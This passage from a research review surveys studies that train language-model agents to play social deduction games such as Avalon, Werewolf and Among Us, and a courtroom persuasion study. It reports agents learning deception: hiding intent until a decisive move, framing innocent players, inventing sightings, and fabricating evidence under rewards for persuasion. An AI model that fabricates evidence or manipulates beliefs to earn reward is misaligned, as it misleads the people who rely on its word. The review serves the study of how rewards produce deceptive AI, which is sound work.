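| Trained policy chooses | 1.07 | 1.13 | 70% | 50% |

The trained policy did best throughout, though it remained far from equilibrium. The random version, which the study by Xu and colleagues did not include, shows that a list of tactics doesn't help without a sensible way to choose from it. Each result comes from only 30 games, so the win rates have a standard error of about 9 points, and the trained policy's lead over the prompted model is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the policy made other players less suspicious of the agent. Against Gemini players, the trained and prompted versions both received 1.10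 votes per game, and against GPT-4 players they received 1.87 and 1.90.

Another experiment used two fixed deals, and every player on a side used the same kind of agent. Averaged over four kinds of opponent, a village with the trained policy won 46 percent of games in the easier deal and 38 percent in the harder one, compared with 33 and 30 percent for a village with prompted choice. The policy helped the Werewolf much less. In the easier deal, the village won 28 percent of games against a trained Werewolf and 31 percent against a prompted one.

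The harder deal directly tests changing sides, because the only Werewolf is a Robber who has just taken the Werewolf card. Training gave this player no measurable advantage, as the village won about 27 percent of games whether the player used the trained policy or prompted choice. Jin and colleagues suggest that Werewolves already win so often that there is little room for improvement.

Zhang and colleagues later tested the same methods in 500 games with a newer language model and randomly mixed players. Players using the trained choice won 48.5 percent overall and those using the prompted choice won 45.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

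### Counting lies

The agent's choice between honesty and deception is recorded before it speaks, so researchers can measure how willing it is to deceive separately from how well it deceives. In the earlier Werewolf studies, someone would have had to read each speech and decide whether it was a lie. With the recorded choices, researchers could give the policy the same discussion twice, once with a Robber card and once with a stolen Werewolf card, and compare how often it chose deception. They could also compare its choices with GPT-4's on the same 1,800 decisions. Jin and colleagues report neither comparison, though they had what they needed for both.

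The count would have limits because the designers made half of the options deceptive. Even a random policy would deceive half the time, as a Villager or as a Werewolf. The policy cannot invent a new kind of lie, and the language model writes the lie because it is instructed to. As with the agent of Xu and colleagues, training changed only the small network, which learned a preference among six labels.

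A label also describes the instruction, and the speech may not match it. A Seer who honestly reports a Werewolf may be wrong if the Robber has since taken that card. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that a speaker can also mislead with true statements. They trained a small language model to rewrite speeches freely and rewarded it when a rewrite made the next player more likely to reply in ways that helped the speaker. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* likewise describes rewarding agents for steering other players' votes.

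In the example, a Robber who has become the Werewolf first accuses Player 5 without giving a reason. In the rewritten speech, the player correctly explains which cards the Troublemaker swapped and concludes that the Werewolf must be someone outside that swap, which is true because the speaker is the Werewolf. The player then casts suspicion on Player 1, an innocent Villager who was also outside the swap. Nearly every factual claim in the speech is accurate, and the player deceives by leaving information out and by voicing a suspicion it knows to be false.

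## Sabotage and the hunt for Merlin in Avalon

Evil players in Avalon sabotage missions, and if the good side completes three missions anyway, the Assassin tries to name Merlin. Sabotage leaves evidence, because everyone knows who was on the failed team. An evil player therefore has to decide whether to sabotage a mission now or vote like a loyal player and keep being chosen for later teams. The guess at Merlin carries no such risk, since it ends the game. Trained agents have gone to both extremes, with some sabotaging almost every mission in a close relative of Avalon and one in Avalon itself saying very little until the final guess.

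### When sabotage gives a player away

A Servant in a five-player game knows that two of the other four players are evil, so each of the four starts with a 50 percent chance of being evil. Suppose a team has one evil member, who sabotages the mission. The table shows the probability a Servant should then assign to that player being evil, based only on the team and the result.

| Where the Servant was | Team of two | Team of three |
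|---|---|---|
| On the team | 100% | 60% |
| Not on the team | 60% | 50% |

In these figures, every pair of evil players that fits the result counts as equally likely. On a two-player team, the loyal member knows who cast the fail vote. A Servant who stayed off a three-player team learns nothing from a fail vote, because only one other player was off the team and at least one of the two evil players had to be on it.

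The second, fourth and fifth missions have three-player teams. In principle, an evil player could vote loyally on the two small teams and still win by sabotaging the three large ones, but this requires a place on every large team. Loyal voting makes most sense early, while neither side has won two missions. Once two missions have failed, another fail vote wins the game, so an evil player has no reason to wait. If two have succeeded, a loyal vote may give the good side its third success, and evil can then win only by identifying Merlin, which the Assassin does one time in three when guessing at random.

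Agents that rely on prompts have to work out for themselves when to sabotage a quest. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, for example, the prompt tells evil players only to choose success or failure "strategically".

### DeepRole learns without talking

DeepRole, an Avalon program by Serrino and colleagues, learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy and only the result of each game as a reward. It combines counterfactual regret minimization, which LSPO later used to choose types of speech, with 45 neural networks. Each network covers one combination of the score and the number of teams proposed so far in the round, and estimates how likely each side is to win from there. The researchers trained the networks for the end of the game first, then used them to train the networks for earlier stages.

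DeepRole assigns a probability to each of the 60 ways of dealing the roles. It rules out deals that contradict what has happened, such as one in which both members of a failed team are good. It then adjusts the remaining probabilities according to how likely the players' actions would have been under each deal. If evil players always sabotaged, a successful mission would prove that everyone on the team was good. If they occasionally don't sabotage, success no longer proves this, and DeepRole can calculate when keeping an evil player hidden is worth letting a mission succeed.

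Serrino and colleagues do not report how often DeepRole's evil players passed up a chance to sabotage. The best evidence about its overall play comes from 2,189 online games that mixed people with DeepRole agents, and from games among people alone. The table gives the percentage of games won by a player who joined four others.

| Player who joined | Four DeepRole agents, as evil | Four DeepRole agents, as good | Four people, as evil | Four people, as good |
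|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 51.4 |
| A person | 57.8 | 25.6 | 59.7 | 40.3 |

As an evil player, DeepRole did about 8 points better than a person, whether the other players were DeepRole agents or people. The lead is more than three times its standard error among DeepRole agents, but only about equal to its standard error among people, where DeepRole played evil in just 43 games, so the lead among people could be due to chance. The people knew which players were machines and could chat freely, while DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. Its success shows that an agent can deceive people in Avalon through votes and proposals alone, although its human partner's messages may have helped.

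When all five players were DeepRole agents, the good side won 34 percent of games, about half the rate Carminati and colleagues calculated for optimal play with private messages. The gap suggests that playing without communication helps the evil side in Avalon, as it does in Werewolf, although DeepRole's play was not necessarily optimal and the rules differed slightly.

Human players commented on two games that show how DeepRole handled the hunt for Merlin. In one, DeepRole played Merlin and voted against teams with no evil players, even though its role revealed who was evil. This frustrated a human Servant, who had worked out who was evil and could not understand why a teammate kept rejecting safe teams. The missions eventually succeeded, and the evil side did not identify Merlin. In the other game, the human player was Merlin and repeatedly proposed teams with no evil players. The missions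 succeeded, but the proposals gave away the player's secret knowledge, and the DeepRole Assassin correctly named the player as Merlin. Serrino and colleagues give no overall rate for correct guesses.

### Strategist writes its own advice

Light, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Strategist*, had a language model improve its play by rewriting its own instructions, leaving its weights unchanged. The instructions consist of a short program that estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position, and a worksheet of questions that the agent answers before it speaks. The language model suggests a change to one of these, and agents test it by playing games or holding discussions with one another. Changes that work well stay in a library for later use. During play, the agent also uses tree search to look ahead through possible sequences of moves, and uses the program to judge the resulting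 positions.

The published examples show more about how Strategist speaks than about when it sabotages missions. One version of the program puts the good side's chance of winning at 80 percent if the proposed team has no evil members and 20 percent if it has any. During a mission, the estimate depends only on whether more missions have succeeded than failed. This version doesn't represent suspicion, so by itself it would treat sabotage as having no downside, and any reason to hold back would have to come from looking ahead to later moves.

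The worksheet for the Assassin is much subtler. The Assassin first has to identify which player seems to understand the game better than an ordinary Servant should, then think of a gentle challenge that might make this player reveal more. It is also supposed to agree quietly with the most influential player and align itself with whoever supports it most, which should help it get onto teams. The Assassin thus looks for its target and gains the good players' trust in the same speech. The language model wrote this plan in plain English, so researchers can read it, unlike a strategy stored in a network's weights.

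Light and colleagues ran 30 six-player games, each with one person and five Strategist agents. The people won 37 percent of the time and the agents 33 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. People's approval votes varied clearly with their roles, whereas Strategist's votes were more alike across roles and so revealed less about its role. The participants rated it better than people at concealment but worse at reasoning and cooperation. The researchers interpret the more uniform voting as deliberate randomisation, but an agent that made less use of the information its role provided would also vote more uniformly. The lower ratings for reasoning are consistent with that explanation too.

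Strategist also beat a version of DeepRole by 44 percent to 33 percent on average. Both had only 160 games of self-play to learn from, which is very little for DeepRole because it depends on training neural networks. The comparison shows that written strategies improve quickly, but not that they are better than a fully trained DeepRole.

### A reward for winning and nothing else

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports experiments in which reinforcement learning changed the language model's own weights. The researchers first trained a model to play one seat in each of six games, while untrained models filled the other seats. The trained player's role varied from game to game. It received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

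The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same or a similar game:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the moves in a game more likely if the game's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group has eight games and the trained player's side wins two of them. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each win has an advantage of about 1.73 and each loss about −0.58. If the side loses all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the results. Even when the side wins some games, every speech and vote in a game gets the same advantage. Ye and colleagues saw this weakness in labelling moves by wins and losses.

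The results were unstable. In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but it averaged only 0.25 over all of training, so most of the increase must have come late or been temporary. In Werewolf, the reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. These figures are very close to 7/8 and 3/8, and if each point on the curve averages only eight games, much of the drop could be luck. One Night Werewolf ended about where it began. The best results came in Secret Hitler, a game of elections and policy votes, where the final reward was about 0.63. However, the average over training was 0.61, so there was little improvement.

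He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had much more success with a similar reward. They first had Qwen3-4B, a small model, imitate winning play by stronger models. They then used GRPO to train it on wins and losses in Werewolf and two word games, with a small penalty for unreadable moves. Each update used 288 games, with 36 deals played eight times each. Against the larger Gemma-3-27B, the model's win rate across the three games was 33 percent before training, 57 percent after imitation and 81 percent after reinforcement learning. The model also improved in all ten further runs, which used half as many games per update.

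A reward for winning can therefore be enough to teach a model to play well, at least after a period of imitation. It is less clear which difference mattered most, because the two studies also used different games, opponents and mixtures of roles. Imitation probably helped a good deal, because a model that already makes sensible moves wins more often, so its groups are more likely to contain both wins and losses to compare.

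### The Assassin that waited

In a further experiment, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* trained the model in one Avalon role at a time, again rewarding only the game's result. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The results for Merlin, the Servant and the Minion remained much noisier.

The Assassin's replies quickly became shorter as its reward rose. Researchers who read its games found that it often gave brief, agreeing answers during the missions and votes and saved its real decision for the end, when it had to name Merlin. Its prompts did not prescribe this tactic, and it received no reward for short answers or for a correct guess in itself. Of the behaviour described so far, this is one of the clearest examples of a deceptive style learned from the game's result alone.

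The rules of Avalon explain why the Assassin could learn more easily than the others. Let m be the chance that the good side completes three missions and h the chance that the Assassin then names Merlin correctly. The evil side's chance of winning is

(1 − m) + m · h

In a game that reaches the final guess, the Assassin wins if it identifies Merlin and loses otherwise. The reward for the whole game is then almost a direct score for that guess, which avoids most of the difficulty of working out which moves deserve credit. A Minion on the same side receives the same reward, but at that stage its result depends on the Assassin's guess. Merlin and the Servants have to succeed through a long series of proposals, votes and arguments, in which no single decision matters nearly as much.

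The formula also shows when keeping quiet is affordable. The table uses invented values to give the evil side's chance of winning.

| | Guess is right one time in three | Guess is right two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| Good side completes three missions in 80% of games | 47% | 73% |
| Good side always completes three missions | 33% | 67% |

Doubling the accuracy of the guess adds 27 percentage points to the evil side's win rate in the top row. The evil side would have to cut the good side's success rate from 80 to 40 percent to gain as much through sabotage alone, with the Assassin still guessing at random. Sabotage matters less as the Assassin gets better at finding Merlin. An evil side that gives up sabotage entirely loses about 13 points if the Assassin guesses at random, but only 7 if the Assassin is right two times in three.

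Short replies may have had other advantages. An Assassin that only agrees is less likely to contradict itself or give away its role, as some of the Werewolves trained by Xu and colleagues did. But an agent that says little can still sabotage a mission with a one-word vote. The researchers describe the Assassin as quiet in conversation but do not report how often it sabotaged missions.

The researchers do not report how often the Assassin named Merlin correctly, before or after training, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Their explanation fits the rules and the difference between the four roles, but it rests on the training curves and their reading of the games. The Assassin also faced untrained models that did not adapt to it, so it may have learned the habits of one particular Merlin, who gave away the same clues in every game. DeepRole's Merlin, which voted against safe teams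 to seem ignorant, would be much harder to identify.

### Learning to read the other players

The researchers also rewarded models directly for working out hidden roles. In Avalon, the model read part of a game and guessed which side each player was on. Qwen2.5-7B improved from about 55 to 78 percent. Its starting score was below the 60 percent it would get in a five-player game by calling everyone good. In Werewolf, where it had to name the Werewolves, its score rose from about 46 to 65 percent.

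Most of this improvement came from making better use of evidence later in the game:

| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B in Avalon | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| First mission | 58% | 71% |
| Second mission | 48% | 85% |
| Third mission | 41% | 80% |

Before training, the model became less accurate as the game went on, although it had more votes and mission results to work with. After training, it was more accurate in the later missions than in the first. The score for identifying Werewolves on the third day similarly rose from 34 to 75 percent. Performance on the Werewolf task improved in all four separate runs, by 15 to 36 percentage points.

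These experiments make it more plausible that the Assassin learned to find Merlin, but they do not test this directly. The evil players already know which side everyone is on, but the Assassin has to work out which good player shares that knowledge. This means looking for someone who avoids evil teammates too reliably, rather than for the signs of sabotage that a Servant looks for.

### A reward for moving votes onto an innocent player

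Another experiment rewarded deception much more directly. In its version of One Night Werewolf, a Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the Werewolf's team. During the discussion, the Minion chose a player other than the Werewolf as its target and earned reward if the other players' final votes went to that target and away from the Werewolf.

The researchers first considered naming the target themselves, but they might have picked someone the other players could not plausibly suspect. Letting the Minion choose made the task more realistic. It also made the task a test of framing innocent players in general, because the Minion had no reason to prefer a target with a dangerous role, such as the Seer, over a plain Villager who had said something suspicious.

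The table gives the change, apparently in percentage points, between the first 20 and last 20 training steps for each of five open models.

| Model | Votes for the chosen target | Votes kept off the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
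| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

Every model improved, but by very different amounts, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B gained much less than Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers repeated the experiment four times with Qwen2.5-7B, votes for the chosen target rose by 16.5, 7.0, 26.3 and 10.9 points. The largest gain was almost four times the smallest, so the smaller differences between models may only reflect variation between runs.

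Because the Minion picked its own target, it could score higher in the first column either by changing minds or by choosing a player the others already suspected. The other two columns are stronger evidence of persuasion. DeepSeek-7B could not have kept so many more votes off the Werewolf just by predicting them, unless something else in the games had also changed. For the three models with small gains, it is harder to tell persuasion from a better choice of target.

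In all four repeat runs, the Minion's speeches became longer, whereas the Assassin's had become shorter. This makes sense because the Minion had to persuade several players before a single vote, while the Assassin made its guess without having to persuade anyone. Longer speeches don't fully explain the gains, however, because DeepSeek-7B gained the most with only a moderate increase in length.

The Minion's behaviour also has a different origin from the Assassin's. The designers rewarded the Minion for moving votes onto an innocent player, so training produced exactly the kind of deception they had chosen to measure. The model worked out only whom to blame and what to say.

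### Winning approval for a team

The researchers tested influence more carefully in Avalon. The trained model saw a game position and a proposed team, then wrote one public message. The other players voted twice, once before reading the message and once after. The model earned reward if the final vote went in the intended direction, and extra reward for moving individual votes that way. Comparing the two votes avoids the problem in the Minion experiment, because a model that only predicted the result would not make the second vote differ from the first.

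The share of team votes that ended as intended rose for all five models, by 21.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 18.1 for GLM-4-9B, 16.3 for DeepSeek-7B, 12.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 10.6 for Qwen3-4B. Other players also became more likely to vote in the intended direction after reading the message. These gains were more even across models than the Minion's. A proposed team gives players a specific choice to argue about, with only yes or no as an answer.

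An evil player needs this skill to get onto a mission, since at least one good player must usually vote for the team. A Servant also needs it to stop a bad team or win approval for a safe one. The experiment rewarded movement in a chosen direction, whether or not the message was honest. It shows that training can make a model more persuasive in Avalon, but it did not measure how much the model lied.

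### Persuasion without a good aim

The researchers argue that a reward for social behaviour should separately assess whether the agent understands the situation, whether its words have the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a good purpose. They warn that rewarding only the effect risks "effective but misaligned influence". An agent rewarded for agreement may learn to encourage conformity, and one rewarded for persuasion may change people's behaviour without making their beliefs more accurate. The Minion is an in-game example of this, since a false belief earned it as much reward as a true one would have.

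A small prompting experiment gives some support to the first part of their argument. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to plan its influence on other players, without also telling it to work out their roles, its win rate on the good side of Werewolf fell from 21 to 12 percent. With both instructions, it rose to 34 percent. More persuasive villagers can also be more effective at getting the wrong player voted out. However, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 24 to 33 percent with the influence instruction alone, and three other models improved slightly.

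The researchers trained the good side in full games of Werewolf. One model controlled all the village players, each with only the information its role allowed. The reward combined correct guesses about roles, influence on votes and useful events such as removing a Werewolf, and it penalized unreadable answers and revealing secret information in public. The researchers recorded wins but did not reward them, yet the win rate rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent in six-player games and from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent in nine-player games.

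These agents became better at exposing Werewolves, so their success is not evidence that they learned to betray. The researchers define a matching reward for Werewolves that turn good players against one another, but their main results in Werewolf are for the village side. Their method also raised the win rate in Avalon from near zero to between 65 and 75 percent.

The trained village also did well against unfamiliar opponents. It won 72 percent of 100 nine-player games against Werewolves played by Kimi-K2.5 and 96 percent against Qwen3-4B, with win rates against seven other models in between. None of these Werewolves had trained against the village, so the results show how much a village can improve when only one side learns, but not how well it would cope with Werewolves trained to exploit its habits.

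Raters in a blind evaluation gave complete games by the trained village an average of 2.52 out of 5, compared with 1.43 for the untrained one. The trained village's play was still unimpressive, and the raters found it only slightly more human-like. The researchers describe the raters as invited people, but they also repeated the analysis without games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that model overlapped with the evaluator. This suggests that a language model did at least some of the rating.

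### Sabotage at every opportunity

The strongest contrast with the quiet Assassin comes from He and colleagues, who tested their model in The Resistance, a game it had never trained on. The Resistance has missions and sabotage but no Merlin or Assassin, so the evil side has no second chance if three missions succeed. The table shows how often evil players cast a fail vote when they were on a mission.

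| Stage of training | Missions sabotaged | Games won as evil |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | |
| After imitation | 64% | |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 98% | 52 of 60 |
| After 240 steps | 60% | 27 of 60 |

Imitation made the model more restrained, and reinforcement learning then made it sabotage almost every time. Sabotaging this openly worked, even though a loyal player on a two-player team can identify the saboteur with certainty. The Gemma players evidently either failed to use such evidence or could not convince the others.

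The results suggest that the fall to 60 percent reflects worse play rather than a subtler strategy in which evil players hold back to win trust, because the model won only about half as many games. It also made more invalid moves and sometimes produced nonsense in the games it had not trained on. He and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to its training games. An evil player's loyal vote is evidence of deception only if there is some sign that it served a purpose.

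The same model also learned to fit in by copying what its opponents said. After 120 steps, 45 percent of the hidden players' speeches in the six games were near-copies, compared with 2 percent after imitation. In one game, a hidden player repeated an innocent player's accusation against somebody else, and the group voted out the wrong person. This resembles the Assassin's short agreements, since in both cases the agent adopts the group's opinion instead of risking its own. The copying had nearly disappeared by 240 steps, so it may have been temporary.

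The share of hidden players' speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 percent after imitation to 34 percent at 180 steps and 40 percent at 240. Over the same period, statements of fact that they knew to be false fell from 13 percent to 7 percent. An accusation is less likely to expose the speaker than a false statement about a vote, because the other players usually cannot check it.

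How openly a trained agent attacks therefore depends largely on what happens after the attack. After sabotaging a mission in The Resistance, a saboteur must keep playing with people who may now suspect it, but it loses if it waits too long to act. An Avalon Assassin can wait because its most valuable attack comes last, when nobody can respond. Counting hostile acts during the missions would make the saboteur look far more dangerous, even though the Assassin may be just as likely to win and its attack is more precisely targeted. For most of the game, an Assassin's short, agreeable replies can look like those of a Servant who has little to say.

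Researchers could test how far the Assassin's restraint depends on the final guess by having the trained agent play The Resistance, which has no such guess, without further training. If the agent became more active there, it would have learned to hold back when doing so helps it win. If it kept agreeing with everyone while the good side completed its missions, it would have learned to stay quiet whether or not that helps.

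## Lies told by the innocent side in Among Us

Avalon's Assassins and saboteurs can hardly win without deceit. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) focused on the innocent players of a similar game, Among Us. They rewarded these players for helping one another find the culprit, but the players still made up evidence.

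### A murder that somebody may have seen

Among Us is an online video game from 2018 in which crewmates do tasks around a map while an imposter among them tries to kill them. Sarkar and colleagues built a text version with four crewmates, one imposter and a small grid of rooms. Players see who is in their room and who is leaving it. A crewmate working on a task sees nothing, which gives the imposter a chance to kill unobserved. When someone reports a body, the survivors each speak twice, in no more than 20 tokens (a short sentence), and then vote on whom to eject.

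The crewmates win by finishing every task or ejecting the imposter. The imposter wins once only one crewmate is left, so after the first kill, one wrong ejection and one more kill are enough.

A Villager in Werewolf has little evidence beyond what people say and how they vote. In Among Us, a statement such as "Green was leaving the room" is either true or false, and another player may have been there to see. The program also logs everyone's movements, and Mirakhor (2026) points out in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* that this makes alibis and accusations checkable. Players cannot read the log, so a researcher can catch a false sighting far more easily than they can.

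### Paying for a correct suspicion

The crewmates were trained from RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model chose its moves from a list of legal ones, wrote its own sentences, and learned without data from human games. It gained 1 point for winning and lost 1 for losing, with extra reward for completing tasks.

This reward taught the model very little about finding the imposter. Even a model that could already do so soon lost the ability during training and voted for everyone with equal probability. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals, both based on a survey. Before the discussion and after each message, the program prompts every living crewmate to say whom they would vote for and records the probabilities.

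The "listening" loss trains a crewmate to name the right player:

listening loss = −log π(q | τ)

Here q is a vote for the real imposter and τ (tau) is everything the crewmate has seen, done and heard. A crewmate who gives the imposter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one who gives 0.8 has a loss of 0.22.

The "speaking" reward goes to whoever has just spoken. Let B be the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the real imposter:

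B_t = Σ π_k(q | τ_k)

speaking reward = B_t − B_t′

The sum runs over every living crewmate k, and t′ is the survey just before the message. Suppose Green is the imposter and the three living crewmates give Green probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so B is 1. One of them says Green was leaving the room with the body. The probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.4, B becomes 1.45, and the speaker earns 0.45, nearly half the value of a win.

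The speaker would earn the same 0.45 without having seen Green, because the reward depends on whether the listeners now suspect the right player, not on the reason the speaker gave.

A rough calculation shows when an invented sighting pays. Take a listener who suspects three players equally, and suppose the sighting raises the accused player's share from 1/3 to 2/3 and halves the other two to 1/6. The speaker gains 1/3 if the accused is the imposter and loses 1/6 if not. If the speaker's suspicion is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

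p/3 − (1 − p)/6

which is positive whenever p is above 1/3. Any hunch better than a blind guess is then worth dressing up as an observation. Saying only "I suspect Green" might raise Green's share to 0.4. With p at 1/2, that earns about 0.017 on average and the invented sighting about 0.083, five times as much. The numbers are made up, and a listener who was in the room at the time could spoil the trick.

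### Results against fixed and trained imposters

Untrained RWKV models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both won less than 20 percent of their games as crewmates. Training with a reward for winning and completing tasks raised the win rate considerably, and adding the listening loss produced another large gain. The speaking reward added comparatively little. With all three, the crewmates won about twice as often as with the first reward alone. Sarkar and colleagues observed that the model already shared its suspicions without the speaking reward, so learning to listen seems to have improved the discussions too.

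In these games the imposter was not learning. The researchers also trained the two sides in alternation, each against the other. Imposters got the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so they earned points for moving the crewmates away from the truth. Across three runs, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 percent.

The trained imposters learned to answer an accusation by accusing another crewmate, in the same style the crewmates used. This sometimes worked because crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed. Untrained imposters did the same to a lesser degree when they faced strong crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to continue in the style of the preceding text, so training probably strengthened the tactic instead of creating it.

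Crewmates also found ways to win without using evidence. When all of them learned together, they sometimes learned to stay silent, which left the imposter as the only speaker and made the vote easy. This won nearly every game until the imposter adapted. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others had to persuade someone who did not share their conventions.

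### Victims who were still talking

The fully trained crewmates name a suspect and often add an apparent observation, such as that Green is leaving the room where the body is. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the crewmates often invent this evidence and say whatever will convince enough players to eject the imposter. The paper gives no count of the false statements, but in four of the six discussions it prints, an innocent player says the murder victim is someone who is alive and taking part in the conversation.

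| Real victim | What an innocent player said | Was the accused the imposter? | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Pink killed Orange | Yes | Orange, who was innocent, ejected |
| Purple | Red killed Blue | Yes | Imposter ejected |
| Blue | Orange killed Red | Yes | Imposter ejected |
| Green | Red probably killed Purple | No, Purple was | Tie, nobody ejected |

In the second discussion, a crewmate called Green begins by saying "I don't know." Red, the imposter, then accuses Green. On its next turn, Green correctly names Red as the killer but gives the wrong victim and room. Blue, the supposed victim, speaks next and agrees that Red is the imposter.

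Three of the four accusations name the real culprit but get the crime wrong, which is roughly what one would expect when the reward depends only on the culprit. But these are poor lies. Players who were elsewhere might believe an invented sighting, but nobody should believe that a player still taking part in the discussion has been murdered. In the first discussion, the crewmate Purple names Pink as the imposter and then, judging by the count, votes with Pink to eject Orange, so what Purple said seems only loosely connected to how it voted.

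### Incentive, confusion or imitation

Sarkar and colleagues lean towards thinking that the crewmates favored convincing statements over true ones, though they also wonder whether a small model is unable to retain what it has observed. They note that people often lie when playing Among Us too, so the model may have learned to lie from human writing.

The best evidence about incentives comes from an experiment with no secret roles. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and anything beyond the list counted as fabrication. Another model played a juror and reported its belief in conviction after every message. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that belief,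 plus a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror's belief started at 10 percent, the prosecutors went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six within 100 training steps.

Fabrication and some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, even after the researchers controlled for differences between cases. The reward did not require fabrication, but it gave the models no reason to avoid it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar result in simulated markets, where training that raised sales by 6.3 percent also raised deceptive marketing by 14 percent, and instructions to stay truthful did not prevent such effects.

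The comparison with Among Us is imperfect because the prosecutor earned reward for a conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty, while a crewmate loses reward by convincing others of the wrong culprit. The prosecutor's incentive more closely resembles that of a Minion in One Night Werewolf who is rewarded for steering votes onto a chosen player. The crewmate's penalty should discourage false accusations, but it doesn't discourage giving false evidence for correct ones.

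There is also good evidence that some of the false statements come from confusion. Mirakhor tested models that had not been trained on the game, and so had never been rewarded for persuasion in it, and found invented facts in 26 percent of crewmates' statements. A filter that checked each statement against the game's records before other players heard it reduced this to 8 percent. One of Sarkar and colleagues' training signals may have added to the problem. To preserve the model's language, they also trained it to predict the next observation, which they say helped it reproduce the patterns of observations in its speech. A model trained this way can easily produce a sentence that reads like a report of a sighting, even when it saw nothing.

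The Old Bailey experiment suggests that confusion and incentive work together. As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognising fabricated claims as false, so some of their fabrications were probably mistakes rather than deliberate deception. However, when Wei and colleagues trained the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, the models used nearly as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Penalising those tactics had a much larger effect, cutting their number by more than half, although coercion fell more than distortion did.

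Imitation of human players is the explanation with the weakest support. RWKV had read a great deal of human text, possibly including talk about Among Us, and the experiment does not rule out an influence. But larger models have read such text too, and they do not generally lie as crewmates. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collected statements from games among seven larger models and found that crewmates rarely lied. The models had to be instructed to assert particular falsehoods to produce enough examples. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) covers 1,100 games played by Llama 3.2 and classes only 2.2 percent of deceptive statements as outright falsehoods and 91 percent as vague or evasive.

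These low figures are compatible with Mirakhor's 26 percent, because a player who misremembers a room says something false without lying. The definition of deception can also raise the figures. In *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), untrained Villagers in Werewolf labelled 107 of 150 of their own statements deceptive, almost the same proportion as the Werewolves did. The researchers attribute much of this to hedging and withholding information. The paper's totals are inconsistent, so the exact proportion deserves little weight.

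The most plausible explanation for the crewmates' lies is that a weak model produced many false statements and training kept those that helped get the imposter ejected. Sarkar and colleagues could have tested this by checking crewmates' statements against the game log in models trained with and without the speaking reward. A higher rate of false sightings in the model trained with it would suggest that rewarding persuasion encouraged the lies. An equal rate would be harder to interpret, because both models were also rewarded for winning, and a crewmate can win by persuading the others to eject the imposter.

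### Deception without a treacherous role

Sarkar and colleagues describe crewmates making up evidence. These crewmates came from the first round of training, in which they learned only as crewmates, against an imposter that was not learning. Their false statements therefore came from the model's own errors and from what the crewmate role rewarded, not from practice at playing the imposter.

A Villager who poses as the Seer usually harms the village, but a crewmate who invents a sighting of the real killer helps its own side, so role alone does not decide whether deception helps. Crewmates with better judgement would gain more from inventing sightings, because they would accuse the right player more often. Listeners have no strong reason to resist these lies, because the listening loss trains them to identify the imposter, and a false report that usually points to the right player still helps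 them do that.

Whether a crewmate's use of invented evidence counts as betrayal depends on the result. The other crewmates rely on the speaker's word, which helps them win if the accusation is correct but gets an innocent player ejected if it is wrong, and they cannot tell the two cases apart. Sarkar and colleagues consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game.

It also affects how to test an agent trained in both roles. If such an agent lied as a Villager, the Villager's own reward could be the cause, even though practice as a Werewolf would be the more obvious explanation. Telling which was responsible would require a comparison with an agent trained only as a Villager.

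Results from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that loses track of who is dead cannot show how a capable model would behave. After the same listening training, larger versions of RWKV were only slightly better at identifying the imposter, at 65 percent for 7 billion parameters against 62 percent for 1.5 billion, but nobody measured whether they were more truthful. The prosecutor models in Wei and colleagues' study were several times larger and still fabricated more as training continued, so the problem is probably not confined to very small models. A stronger crewmate would presumably stop naming living players as victims. Its invented sightings would then fit the known facts, and other players would find them much harder to recognise.

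## What training added to what untrained models already do

Without counts from before and after training, we can't tell how much the training added to the Among Us crewmates' lying. The same problem affects most of the agents described so far, because language models already lie in these games without being trained on them. Models that have only been prompted deny murders, blame innocent players, pose as the Seer and vote against their own partners, so only behavior beyond this can be attributed to training.

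### Untrained killers in 2023

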